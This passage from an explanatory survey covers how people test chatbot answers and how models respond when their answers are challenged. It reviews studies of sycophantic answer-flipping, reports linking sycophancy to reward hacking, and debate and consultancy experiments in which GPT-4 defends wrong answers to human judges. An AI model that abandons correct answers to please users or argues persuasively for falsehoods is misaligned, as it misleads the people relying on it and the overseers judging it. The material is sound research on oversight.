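Filan suspects that the newer model succeeded because it is more capable in general and because it has a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. The new tokenizer uses more pieces for the same text, which might make accents easier to handle separately. A commenter tested this idea by running Greek phrases from the exercise through both tokenizers, which split the Greek into essentially the same pieces. The only clear difference was in the row of underscores that marks a gap, which the new tokenizer keeps whole and the old one splits in two.

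That is evidence against the tokenizer explanation, though the commenter could not read Greek and tried only a few phrases. Filan also noticed that Opus 4.7 catches wrong vowel-length marks in his Latin, which earlier models never did. He saw this as a possible sign of better tokenization, but a model better at ancient languages for any other reason would catch these errors too.

Filan guesses that the exercise put the older model in the position of an English speaker learning Greek, who would find accents hard. The translation result fits this guess, since the model got the accents right when asked to write Greek and wrong when asked to complete a learner's worksheet. Filan doesn't know how anyone could prove or disprove the guess.

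### Whether the exercise was fair

At least one person objected that filling in a blank normally means copying a word from the list unchanged, so a model could reasonably leave the accents alone. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require students to change the words, such as by changing a noun's case. He also pointed out that Opus 4.6 was already changing some accents. In nearly every attempt, it changed ἀλλά ("but") to ἀλλὰ, as the accent rules require when another word follows.

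This example largely answers the objection, because the model's answer was wrong on either reading. If words should go in unchanged, ἀλλὰ was a mistake, and if they should change to fit their surroundings, Ἑλληνικόν was a mistake.

The objection still points to a difficulty for the entrants, who had to guess what standard Filan would apply, even though the exercise was for beginners and had one-word answers. He first asked for classical Attic Greek, the dialect that classics departments usually teach. Ten days later he relaxed this to standard Ancient Greek, after learning that at least one word in the exercise was not Attic.

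### Readers' questions for Claude

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ran a public test of Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 to check a theory about why people disagree over what AI can already do. According to the theory, sceptics don't pay for the best models, so they form their opinions from Google's automatic summaries and screenshots of embarrassing mistakes. Alexander asked readers to send real questions rather than trick ones, and to say whether the answers surprised them. He aimed to answer at least twenty people.

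He promised to show the first result and any later turns, but he still chose which questions to put to the model. He also planned to continue a conversation if the first answer was mediocre, so a fluent wrong answer may get no follow-up. He invited other paying subscribers to answer questions he didn't reach, but set rules only for himself.

Surprise is also a poor measure of correctness, because a reader who doesn't know the answer can be pleasantly surprised by a wrong one. The person who asked may be better able to judge, but anyone else would have needed about an hour to check each reply, since Alexander had suggested questions that would take about that long to research.

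Alexander also added a line to his Claude settings warning that he might be testing the model's capabilities and asking it to think hard and search the web whenever it might otherwise make something up. He considered this fair because any user can do the same. Most users don't, so the test shows what a well-instructed model can do rather than what a typical user would see.

### Knuth's twenty questions

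Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has published two accounts of questions put to chatbots, three years apart. For the first, Knuth (2023) wrote twenty questions before seeing any answers and had a graduate student put them to ChatGPT. He published the questions and replies word for word, followed by his own verdicts. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but the exchange shows how much a questioner's verdict depends on what they know.

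One question was how many chapters Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has. ChatGPT replied that it has 51 and an epilogue, in three parts of 18, 17 and 16 chapters. The book actually has 77 chapters and no epilogue. ChatGPT's numbers do add up to 51, so checking the arithmetic would only have made a reader more confident. Knuth remarked that anybody who didn't know the book would find the answer almost impossible to doubt.

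He asked ChatGPT a question on his own subject: why does the mathematics program Mathematica give the wrong value for a particular binomial coefficient? ChatGPT said the program incorrectly gives 0. He saw the mistake at once, since the program actually gives 1 and the correct value is 0.

The list also included a follow-up question. Knuth asked where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan on 4 July, and ChatGPT named the city of Kagoshima, giving a latitude of about 30 degrees north. He then asked "Why did you say that?" to test whether ChatGPT could tell what "you" and "that" referred to. It replied that it had entered the date and location into a solar calculator, and Knuth thought it passed easily. He did not remember enough physics to judge the original answer.

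One of his correspondents did. The sun is never directly overhead north of about 23.5 degrees latitude, so Kagoshima is about eight degrees too far north. A working solar calculator could not have given that result, so the chatbot's explanation was also false. Asking why had made the wrong answer more convincing. A better follow-up would have been to ask how far north the sun can be directly overhead, because anyone can look that up.

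### A problem that a proof could settle

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a question that nobody knew the answer to. It concerns a grid of m × m × m points. Three one-way roads leave each point, one to the next point in each of the three directions, and a road that leaves one side of the grid comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the roads into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once, by a method that works for every m above 2. Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for each m from 4 to 16 by experiment, but neither of them had a general method.

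Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's exact wording. All the guidance that Knuth reports was about procedure rather than the mathematics. Stappers told Claude to write down its progress after every attempt and had to remind it repeatedly. He also restarted Claude when random errors stopped it, which lost some earlier results. Claude made 31 attempts in about an hour. After the 25th, it concluded that computer searches could find individual solutions but not a general construction. The last attempt produced a short program that gave valid results for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

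Stappers then ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked all 50 times. That is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that the program works for larger odd m. Knuth's analysis shows that a pattern can work for small m and then fail. For m = 3 there are 11,502 possible round trips. When he extended them to m = 5 by a fixed rule, only 1,012 still worked, and 16 of those failed at m = 7. The remaining 996 work for every odd m.

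Knuth proved that Claude's construction works for every odd m. Kim Morrison, from the community around the proof-checking program Lean, soon produced a version of the proof that the program could verify. The answer is therefore right however it was found, but the restarts, the reminders and the 30 unsuccessful attempts are relevant to whether Claude could have found it unaided. Stappers seems to have contributed persistence rather than mathematics, but without him the session might have ended at the first random error.

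The next conversation can go differently, as it did for even values of m. Claude had found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general pattern. When Stappers asked it to continue, it got stuck and eventually could not write and run its test programs correctly. It made partial progress in a later session of about four hours, in which Stappers helped by suggesting a particular Google solver, a hint about method.

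Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex to generate a construction for even m from 8 up. He tested it on every even value up to 200 and some up to 2,000. When he asked GPT-5.4 Pro for a rigorous proof, it wrote a 14-page paper that he did not have to edit.

In 2023, Knuth could grade a reply only if he or someone he knew already had the facts. In 2026, he could confirm that an answer was right when nobody had known it beforehand. Answers to most expert questions, such as the doctor's about two drugs, can't be confirmed this way.

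### Experts judging answers in their own fields

When an answer can't be checked with a proof, researchers usually rely on an expert's opinion instead. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing, to write ten questions each, half common in their field and half specialised. The researchers put all 100 questions to ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search, and the experts rated the answers from 1 to 5.

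The answers averaged 4.5 for coherence, but only 111 of the 200 received one of the top two grades for accuracy, and 38 received one of the bottom two. Nearly all the answers read well, so a non-expert could not easily pick out the accurate ones by the quality of the writing. Both systems are now obsolete, so the accuracy figures are only of historical interest.

Peskoff and Stewart advise caution with the average grades because the experts had such different standards. The opera expert asked whether the singer Maria Callas was American. Callas was born in New York to Greek parents and later took Greek citizenship. ChatGPT answered no and got 1 out of 5 for accuracy, and YouChat answered yes and got 2. The neuroscientist rated an answer completely accurate although it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find.

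Three of the ten experts would have recommended ChatGPT for professional use and none YouChat, though seven endorsed each system for general questions about their field. The experts saw only single replies, and Peskoff and Stewart acknowledge that this doesn't capture what a conversation might have achieved. The family doctor among the experts thought being able to "drill down" with further questions was one of a chatbot's advantages.

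Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, observed more closely how experts look for mistakes. Ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center each chose three papers they had written and wrote twelve questions about them. Before the sessions, a system built on Mixtral, a small open model that was old by then, generated answers from passages in the papers. In two-hour sessions, the scientists read the answers for the first time and commented aloud. They then reviewed the answers again using a checklist of 34 questions about known kinds of error.

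All ten scientists compared the answers with their papers, and they were strict about numbers, tables and equations. Only one set out to check the citations, but some of the others happened to notice wrong ones, including a scientist who saw errors in their own name. The table shows how many scientists reported some of the errors in each half of the session.

| Error in the answer | Reported without the checklist | Reported with the checklist |
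|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the paper says | 10 | 0 |
| Left out important details | 8 | 1 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Gave page, section or table numbers that don't exist | 1 | 2 |
| Invented a citation or part of one | 1 | 8 |

The checklist always came second, so a second reading may account for some of the later discoveries. But a second reading alone would not explain why the additional discoveries were so concentrated in citations. Because the scientists knew their papers, they had many concerns about the content, but they had almost none about the references. If they had been testing the chatbot with follow-up questions, most of them would therefore have accepted an invented citation without asking about it. A checklist helps catch such citations, though the scientists found this one tiring.

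The scientists also revised some of their judgements. When an answer was unexpected, they considered whether their wording had invited it and whether the model's interpretation was reasonable. One said that the system had answered differently than expected, "Maybe in part because of the way I asked it." This is fair to the model, but it also means that a questioner in doubt can accept a wrong answer by reinterpreting the question to fit it.

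Another part of the study suggests that a second questioner is most useful if they have a different background. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two scientists and a model developer comment on an earlier set of 68 answers. They made 49 kinds of observation, of which 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one case, a scientist noticed that an answer had left out the main test of a microphone array, while the developer noticed only that the answer lacked detail.

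### What a case report can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Stappers' session shows that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve a problem that Knuth had worked on for several weeks. The Greek contest shows that people can work hard at checking an answer and still get it wrong, and that several models can approve the same mistake. A single failure is weaker evidence that a model can't do something, as Filan found when he tried Opus 4.7 with the wrong setting.

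Case reports can't show how often such results occur, because people decide what to publish after seeing the result. Filan built a contest around his exercise because the model got it wrong, and Knuth wrote his note because the model got something right. If 1,000 people each bring a different unsolved problem to a model that can solve 1% of them, about ten will have a success to report. Readers who see only those ten reports won't know about the other 990 attempts.

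Even a published count of failures is consistent with a wide range of success rates. If a strategy worked 14% of the time, twenty independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so twenty failures would not rule out that rate. Filan's contest provides less information than twenty independent attempts would, because some entrants used other models, many used the same two strategies, and those who posted in the comments could read one another's attempts. Estimating how often follow-up questions help or mislead requires choosing the questions before anyone has seen the answers and counting every attempt.

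## Experiments on how models respond when their answers are challenged

Researchers measure how often a follow-up helps or misleads by asking a model hundreds of questions with an answer key and giving the same follow-up after each one. Most have studied challenges, which can be worded the same way whatever the model answered. They compare the answers before and after the challenge and call any change a flip. Many treat flips as a sign of sycophancy, although a model may also flip because it has found a mistake.

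### The four outcomes of a challenge

When challenged, a model may keep a right answer or change it, and it may keep a wrong answer, correct it, or replace it with another wrong one. Some studies count that last outcome as staying wrong. A questioner without the answer key sees only whether the answer changed. For that person, the strength of a kept answer as evidence is given by a likelihood ratio, which is the share of right answers the model keeps divided by the share of wrong answers it keeps.

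*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) gives the rates needed to calculate it. Across the paper's seven tasks, GPT-4's first answer was right 88.4% of the time. When challenged, GPT-4 changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. The following counts apply those averages to 1,000 questions.

| First answer | Kept after the challenge | Changed after the challenge |
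|---|---|---|
| Right (884) | 792 | 92 |
| Wrong (116) | 81 | 35, to the right answer or another wrong one |

When challenged, GPT-4 kept 89.6% of its right answers and 69.7% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If it kept its answer, the chance that the answer was right rose from 88% to 91%. When it changed its answer, the original had been right in 92 of 127 cases (72%), so a questioner who treated every change as a sign of error would usually have rejected a right answer.

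If a model rarely changes its answers when challenged, its persistence is not necessarily better evidence that they are right. PaLM 2 Bison, a Google model in the same experiment, kept 90.3% of its right answers and 87.5% of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.03, so keeping an answer was almost no evidence that it was right. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a ratio of 2.2, but it abandoned more than half of its right answers.

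### Bare doubt

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues held 67,640 short conversations with ten models, on tasks such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. When challenged, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. Every model became less accurate, even though each was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. This happened because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones, and they could replace a wrong answer with another wrong answer.

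Small differences in the wording of the challenge had large effects on the ten models tested, all of which are now obsolete. "Are you sure?" made them give up 25% of their right answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" made them give up 54%.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, tested more recent models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. After each first answer, they replied "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" in separate copies of the conversation.

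| Model | Right at first, out of 200 | "Are you sure?": right lost | "Are you sure?": wrong corrected | "You are wrong!": right lost | "You are wrong!": wrong corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Neither follow-up gives any information about the problem, but "Are you sure?" cut GPT-5.2's score from 133 to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by that question but lost 93 of its 131 right answers when told it was wrong. A tester who tried only one of the two phrases would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model is steadier.

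The counts give only a minimum for the likelihood ratio, because they do not separate wrong answers that stayed the same from those that changed to another wrong answer. When Gemini 3 Pro was told that it was wrong, the minimum was 1.4, based on only 31 wrong first answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the minimum was about 0.35, so keeping an answer might have been evidence that it was wrong.

Saadat and Nemzer also combine the outcomes into a score out of 100, which equals the average of a model's accuracy before and after the challenge. GPT-5.2 scored 50 for "Are you sure?". A model that got half the questions right and never changed an answer would also score 50.

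In a third copy of each conversation, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the ratings for right answers and subtracted those for wrong ones. They interpret Gemini 3 Pro's total of 13,795 as good calibration, but it would have scored 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time. GPT-5.2's total of 8,543 is more informative, because the same strategy would have scored only 6,600. Its ratings must therefore have been lower on average when it was wrong. This makes them somewhat useful, even though the model abandoned 72 right answers when asked if it was sure.

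Models sometimes change their answers even when the user expresses no doubt, so the share of answers changed after an objection can overstate the objection's effect. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this by replaying each conversation without the user's objection and just asking the model to answer again. On longer arithmetic problems, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed up to 26% of its answers.

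Researchers asked eleven models whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable, then challenged their verdicts. Some objections only questioned the verdict, and others stated the opposite one. How the models ranked in giving way to one type was unrelated to how they ranked for the other, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt.

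Flips were also far more common on stories where the model's verdict had varied when Huang and Zhang asked for it repeatedly in fresh conversations. The effect of an objection was nearly 40 points larger on these stories than on those where all 21 verdicts had agreed. A flip may therefore mean that the model was close to undecided, which a questioner could also learn by asking the original question several times. But consistent answers do not guarantee that a model will hold firm, since Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its verdict 17.5 points more often than in the control on stories where its verdicts had all agreed.

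### An argument for a wrong answer

A questioner who has read something misleading may give the model a reason to change its answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such reasons, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. They first told a model to write an argument for a wrong option. In a new conversation, they asked the model the question without the argument. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, described only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked again.

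The seven models gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective than single sentences. When Nikeghbal and colleagues added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. A questioner who pastes in a reply from another conversation and says the model wrote it may therefore be adding pressure on the model to change its answer.

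Flip rates also varied by subject, although differences between models explained far more of the variation. Averaged over all seven models, the flip rate was 21% in elementary mathematics, 69% in virology, 75% in professional law and 81% in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest this is because mathematical answers can be worked out and verified, while law and ethics leave more room for plausible counterarguments. If so, models are most easily argued out of right answers in fields where answers are also hardest for the questioner to check.

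Some of the models that held most firmly to their answers also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that changed the most models' answers. GPT-5.1 had written 24% of these, more than any other model. A capable model can evidently write a convincing explanation of a wrong answer on request.

The experiments challenged only right answers, so their results give no likelihood ratio, and a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. They also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which many users would leave on.

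### A rebuttal from the user

In ordinary use, a person who disagrees with a model may well be right. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested both correct and incorrect challenges in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They collected questions on which two models disagreed and gave one model the other's answer as a rebuttal. About half of the first answers were right, and whenever the first answer was wrong, the rebuttal gave the right one. They compared these conversations with new sessions in which the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them.

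| How the model met the other answer | Right answers it gave up | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, in a new session | 31% | 56% |
| The other model's full reasoning, as a rebuttal | 45% | 66% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |
| Only the other answer, in a formal request to assess it | 16% | 32% |

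These figures are averages over eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and several Llama models, most of which have since been replaced. "The answer should be C" was the most persuasive rebuttal, even though it gives no reason. It led models to correct almost every wrong answer, but also to change three-quarters of their right answers to wrong ones. Having models compare the two answers side by side gave the best balance of corrections over losses. Every model except GPT-4o mini was less likely to adopt the other answer in this comparison than when a user presented the same reasoning as a rebuttal.

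Someone who has two candidate answers can copy this by opening a new conversation and asking for a comparison. It will probably help them less than the table suggests, because Kim and Khashabi always paired a wrong answer with a correct alternative. A questioner who doesn't know the answer may offer a second wrong one, leaving no correct answer to choose.

### A false claim repeated several times

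Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a questioner repeatedly states the same mistaken belief. They asked eight small models 1,500 factual questions and continued only with questions the model answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the answer, confidently asserted a false one, insisted on it and finally appealed to authority. The user stopped as soon as the model adopted the false answer, which happened in 52% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

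They then asked the question again, both in the same conversation and in a fresh one. Of the 300 times Llama 3.2 3B had adopted the false answer, it gave the right one only 24 times in the same conversation, but 267 times in a fresh one. R1-Distill-Qwen, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, had adopted the false answer 62 times. It gave the right one all 62 times in the same conversation and 54 times in a fresh one. A model could therefore still produce the right answer after agreeing with a false one, and some models did so without a fresh conversation.

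The wording of the final question differed between the two conditions, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller set with identical wording. Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases with the full history and 41 of 46 without it. The Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested showed no statistically reliable difference. Six larger models, accessed through online services, showed no general benefit from starting a fresh conversation. In 87 cases of adoption, they were right 79 times when the conversation continued and 75 times in a fresh one.

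Deleting a false claim from a conversation is more reliable than asking a model to forget it. In Shnaidman (2026), *Reset Is Not Recovery*, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer and then withdrew it. The experiment tested seven older open models on two sets of questions, making 14 combinations. Retractions, instructions to ignore the claim and requests to verify the answer restored the model's original behaviour in only two or three combinations. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, as expected, because the model then receives almost the same text as if the argument had never happened.

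Adding trusted evidence while leaving the false claims in place also raised accuracy, from 37% to 93%. But Shnaidman made that evidence from the benchmark's own answers, so a questioner who had it would no longer need the test.

Whenever a model reversed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question twice in fresh conversations and accepted the answer only if both responses agreed. Across two models, this eliminated the few false answers that had persisted, 2 in 200. But on a separate set of 200 cases in which the user's correction was genuine, the number of right final answers fell from 163 to none because the fresh conversations no longer contained the correction.

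### Correct feedback from someone who knows

Models often mishandle an expert's correction, even though it should be the easiest kind of follow-up to use. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this happens. The model may introduce an error into a correct part of its answer, ignore the correction, or accept it and then make a new mistake later on.

In one experiment, researchers gave small open models up to ten chances to answer a question. After each wrong attempt, GPT-5 mini, which had the answer key, pointed out the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. On open-ended questions from GPQA, the difficult science benchmark described earlier, Gemma 3 4B got 5.6% right on its first, unaided attempt and 27% after ten rounds with this help. Qwen2.5 7B went from 10% unaided to 46% with help.

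The models did much better when a program put the correction directly into their own text. The program replaced the faulty sentence, deleted whatever depended on it and had the model continue from there. Gemma then reached 53% and Qwen 69%. Most of the gain remained when the models received the edited text as an ordinary new message, with the old conversation still in place (52% and 61%). Showing a model exactly where a correction belongs seems to matter more than removing its earlier mistakes.

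Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles with many separate cells, which let them track individual corrections. With ordinary feedback, the models kept more than 90% of the cells they already had right. As the conversation grew longer, they adopted fewer of the corrections they received and fixed fewer of the errors that nobody had mentioned, eventually less than a tenth. An expert who finds the model unresponsive to corrections by round eight may do better to start again with a corrected draft.

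Fifteen researchers also used both direct editing and conversation to improve a model's summaries of papers they knew. They rated direct editing better than conversation on every measure, especially fatigue, but preferred a mixture of the two. One complaint about conversation was that "previously accepted edits are undone", so each new version needs checking from the beginning.

### Why models give way

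The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train chatbots on people's preferences. Raters compare replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. Saadat and Nemzer point out that a rater may prefer a polite apology to a reply that repeats the original answer. They cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that both people and the automated systems trained to imitate them sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

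That mechanism is plausible but may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of right answers that each copy abandoned when a simulated user argued against them.

| Stage of training just completed | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
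|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 66% | 78% | 59% |
| Imitating example conversations | 53% | 61% | 51% |
| Learning from preferences | 48% | 64% | 45% |
| Final model | 43% | 68% | 46% |

All three models changed their answers under challenge most often before they were trained to be assistants. Preference training made two of them less likely to change their answers and one slightly more likely. In a separate test of how often models agreed with users' opinions, most of the increase in two of the models came during training on example conversations, before preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the causes of sycophancy in all their training data. In 2023, Laban and colleagues had also seen answers change under challenge, both in models trained with human feedback and in models trained without it.

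These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and a company that trains heavily on its users' ratings could get a different result. But the experiment does show that a model can give up its answer when challenged even without preference training.

A broader hypothesis is that models learn to seek the approval of whatever grades them, whether a person or a program. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite work from 2024 that links sycophancy to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A model that aims to please the user should give way whenever the user seems unhappy, but one that aims to please a grader might hold firm if the conversation looks like a test of accuracy. If so, a follow-up test could make a model look steadier than it is in everyday use.

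Yang and colleagues' results offer a little evidence about training models with graders other than people. In their last stage of training, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were rewarded for answers that could be checked automatically. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during that stage, but Tülu 3's barely changed, so this kind of training doesn't reliably reduce or increase sycophancy.

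### When changing an answer is right

One objection to all these experiments is that a good adviser should sometimes change their mind. Laban and colleagues mention research on exams in which students usually gained marks by changing answers after careful thought. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, as finding that models gave way to rebuttals about 58% of the time, and that most of these changes were from wrong to right. Counting every change as a failure would penalise those corrections.

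A model that corrects a wrong answer after a challenge may be responding to evidence, or it may agree with whatever the user says and the user happens to be right. To separate these explanations, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, varied what the user provided. After a right answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. After a wrong answer, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one.

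Llama 3.1 8B gave up 71% of its right answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones when given evidence. Qwen3 8B gave up only 17% of its right answers and corrected 54% of its wrong ones. All four models in the study made fewer corrections when the same evidence was presented as the user's own opinion, so the source of the information affected their responses.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. After such training on a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong ones about 50 points less often. This trade-off was common but not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same model improved in both respects. Ma and colleagues found that the parts of the network involved in the two behaviours overlap, which may explain why it is hard to change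 one alone.

A questioner can look for signs that the model has reconsidered the problem. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers and noted whether the replies to a challenge contained new calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. At least 85% of the recalculated answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated an opposing opinion. The two models could therefore have similar flip rates, Sonnet because it recalculated and Haiku because it deferred to the user.

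However, asking for a detailed explanation before challenging an answer may make a mistake harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang inserted a full calculation with one error into the conversation, Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to give up the wrong result than when they inserted only the result. The effect depended on the model and the type of objection.

### Whether newer models hold firmer

Within a model family, larger models tend to stick to their answers more when challenged. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the flip rate in the Qwen3.5 family fell from 64% to 39% to 17.5% as size increased. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports the same tendency, and that training models to reason also helps, but less than size does. Size is a poor guide to flip rates across families, since Llama 3.3 70B flipped almost twice as often as a Qwen model an eighth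 as large.

Comparisons over time are harder because most studies use different questions and challenges. For example, GPT-4 changed 10% of its right answers when challenged on classification tasks in 2023, and GPT-5.2 changed 54% when asked "Are you sure?" about difficult mathematics in 2026. Newer models have also since replaced GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Huang and Zhang's October 2026 study offers the best comparison because it gave the same moral stories to successive models. When the user expressed mild doubt, Sonnet 5 was steadier than Sonnet 4.6, with 4 extra flips per 100 verdicts compared with Sonnet 4.6's 15. When the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, Sonnet 5 was much less steady, with 25.5 extra flips compared with 3. Neither challenge had a measurable effect on Claude Opus 5. The stories have no answer key, so its firmness could reflect either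 sound judgement or a reluctance to reconsider, and telling these apart would require questions with known answers.

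## Experiments on whether questioning leads people to the right answer

A follow-up test is useful only if the questioner ends up closer to the truth. Researchers have studied this by giving people questions they can't answer, letting them question an adviser, and checking their verdicts against an answer key. Some experiments found large gains and one found none. The results seem to depend on whether the adviser was told to defend a wrong answer and whether the person could check anything the adviser wrote.

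### Questioning a helpful assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) paired non-experts with a chatbot that often made mistakes. In this design, called sandwiching, the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers mark the results against the answers experts would give.

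One group answered exam questions from MMLU, the multi-subject benchmark mentioned earlier. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. Every question had four options. The assistant was an Anthropic model that is long obsolete. Participants could ask it anything and could restart the conversation if they suspected it had made something up. They later answered a different set of questions without it.

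| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Reading questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model scored about ten points higher than the model did at its best unaided, and much higher than people working alone. On the reading questions, they could check the replies because the story was on the screen. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it.

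The exam questions are closer to a follow-up test because participants could not look anything up. Participants learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and facts before asking for the answer, which one participant said helped them "not get primed into believing false answers". Another method was to ask about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question, restarting between questions, and look for contradictions. The average conversation had 11 turns and two restarts.

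The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from follow-up questions, because no group saw only the model's first answer. A person who simply overruled the model on subjects they knew would also have beaten it. Bowman and colleagues report results for only eight people. They excluded two others who scored 84% and 89% without help, because the design requires participants who need the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which real questioners don't get, although accuracy improved by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves.

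### How consultancy works

Bowman and colleagues' assistant had no reason to defend a wrong answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, studied what happens when the adviser does. Their set-up, called consultancy, has an adviser (the consultant) and a less informed judge:

1. The researchers pick a hard question about a QuALITY story, together with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The consultant can read the story and the judge can't.
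2. A random draw decides which answer the consultant must defend, with a 50% chance of each.
3. The consultant argues for that answer and may quote the story. The software highlights real quotations, so the judge knows that they are word for word.
4. The judge asks questions or raises doubts, and states how likely each answer is to be right.
5. The judge either continues, at a small cost to their score, or stops. The latest probabilities are the verdict.

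Michael and colleagues compared this with debate, in which a second expert defends the other answer. Each debater gets half the space of a consultant, so the judge reads no more per round than with a consultant. The AI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

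Of the two, consultancy is closer to a follow-up test, because one person questions one adviser and decides when to stop. But a consultancy judge has the advantage of seeing two candidate answers and knowing that one is right.

### Human consultants and GPT-4

The human advisers were mostly members of New York University's debate team, and the AI adviser was GPT-4. The judges were always people, and the table shows how often they chose the right answer in 413 sessions.

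| Adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

Judges nearly always began close to 50%, so questioning even an unreliable consultant helped. Debate was significantly better than consultancy only when the advisers were human. Some of that difference may have other causes, because the team introduced consultancy several months into the study and the mix of participants changed over time.

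The averages combine very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. The theory of fallible verifiers takes this kind of rate, the false-pass rate, as given. If the random draw assigned right and wrong answers equally often, judges must have accepted right answers about 88% of the time to reach 74% overall accuracy. Acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.2 (88/40).

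With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges accepted 13% of wrong answers and 74% of right ones, a ratio of about 5.7. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges could often catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to argue for the other side. When it defended the right answer, there was no lie to find, but judges could not be sure they hadn't missed one. Asking for more evidence often didn't help, because about a quarter of what GPT-4 quoted was text it had already quoted.

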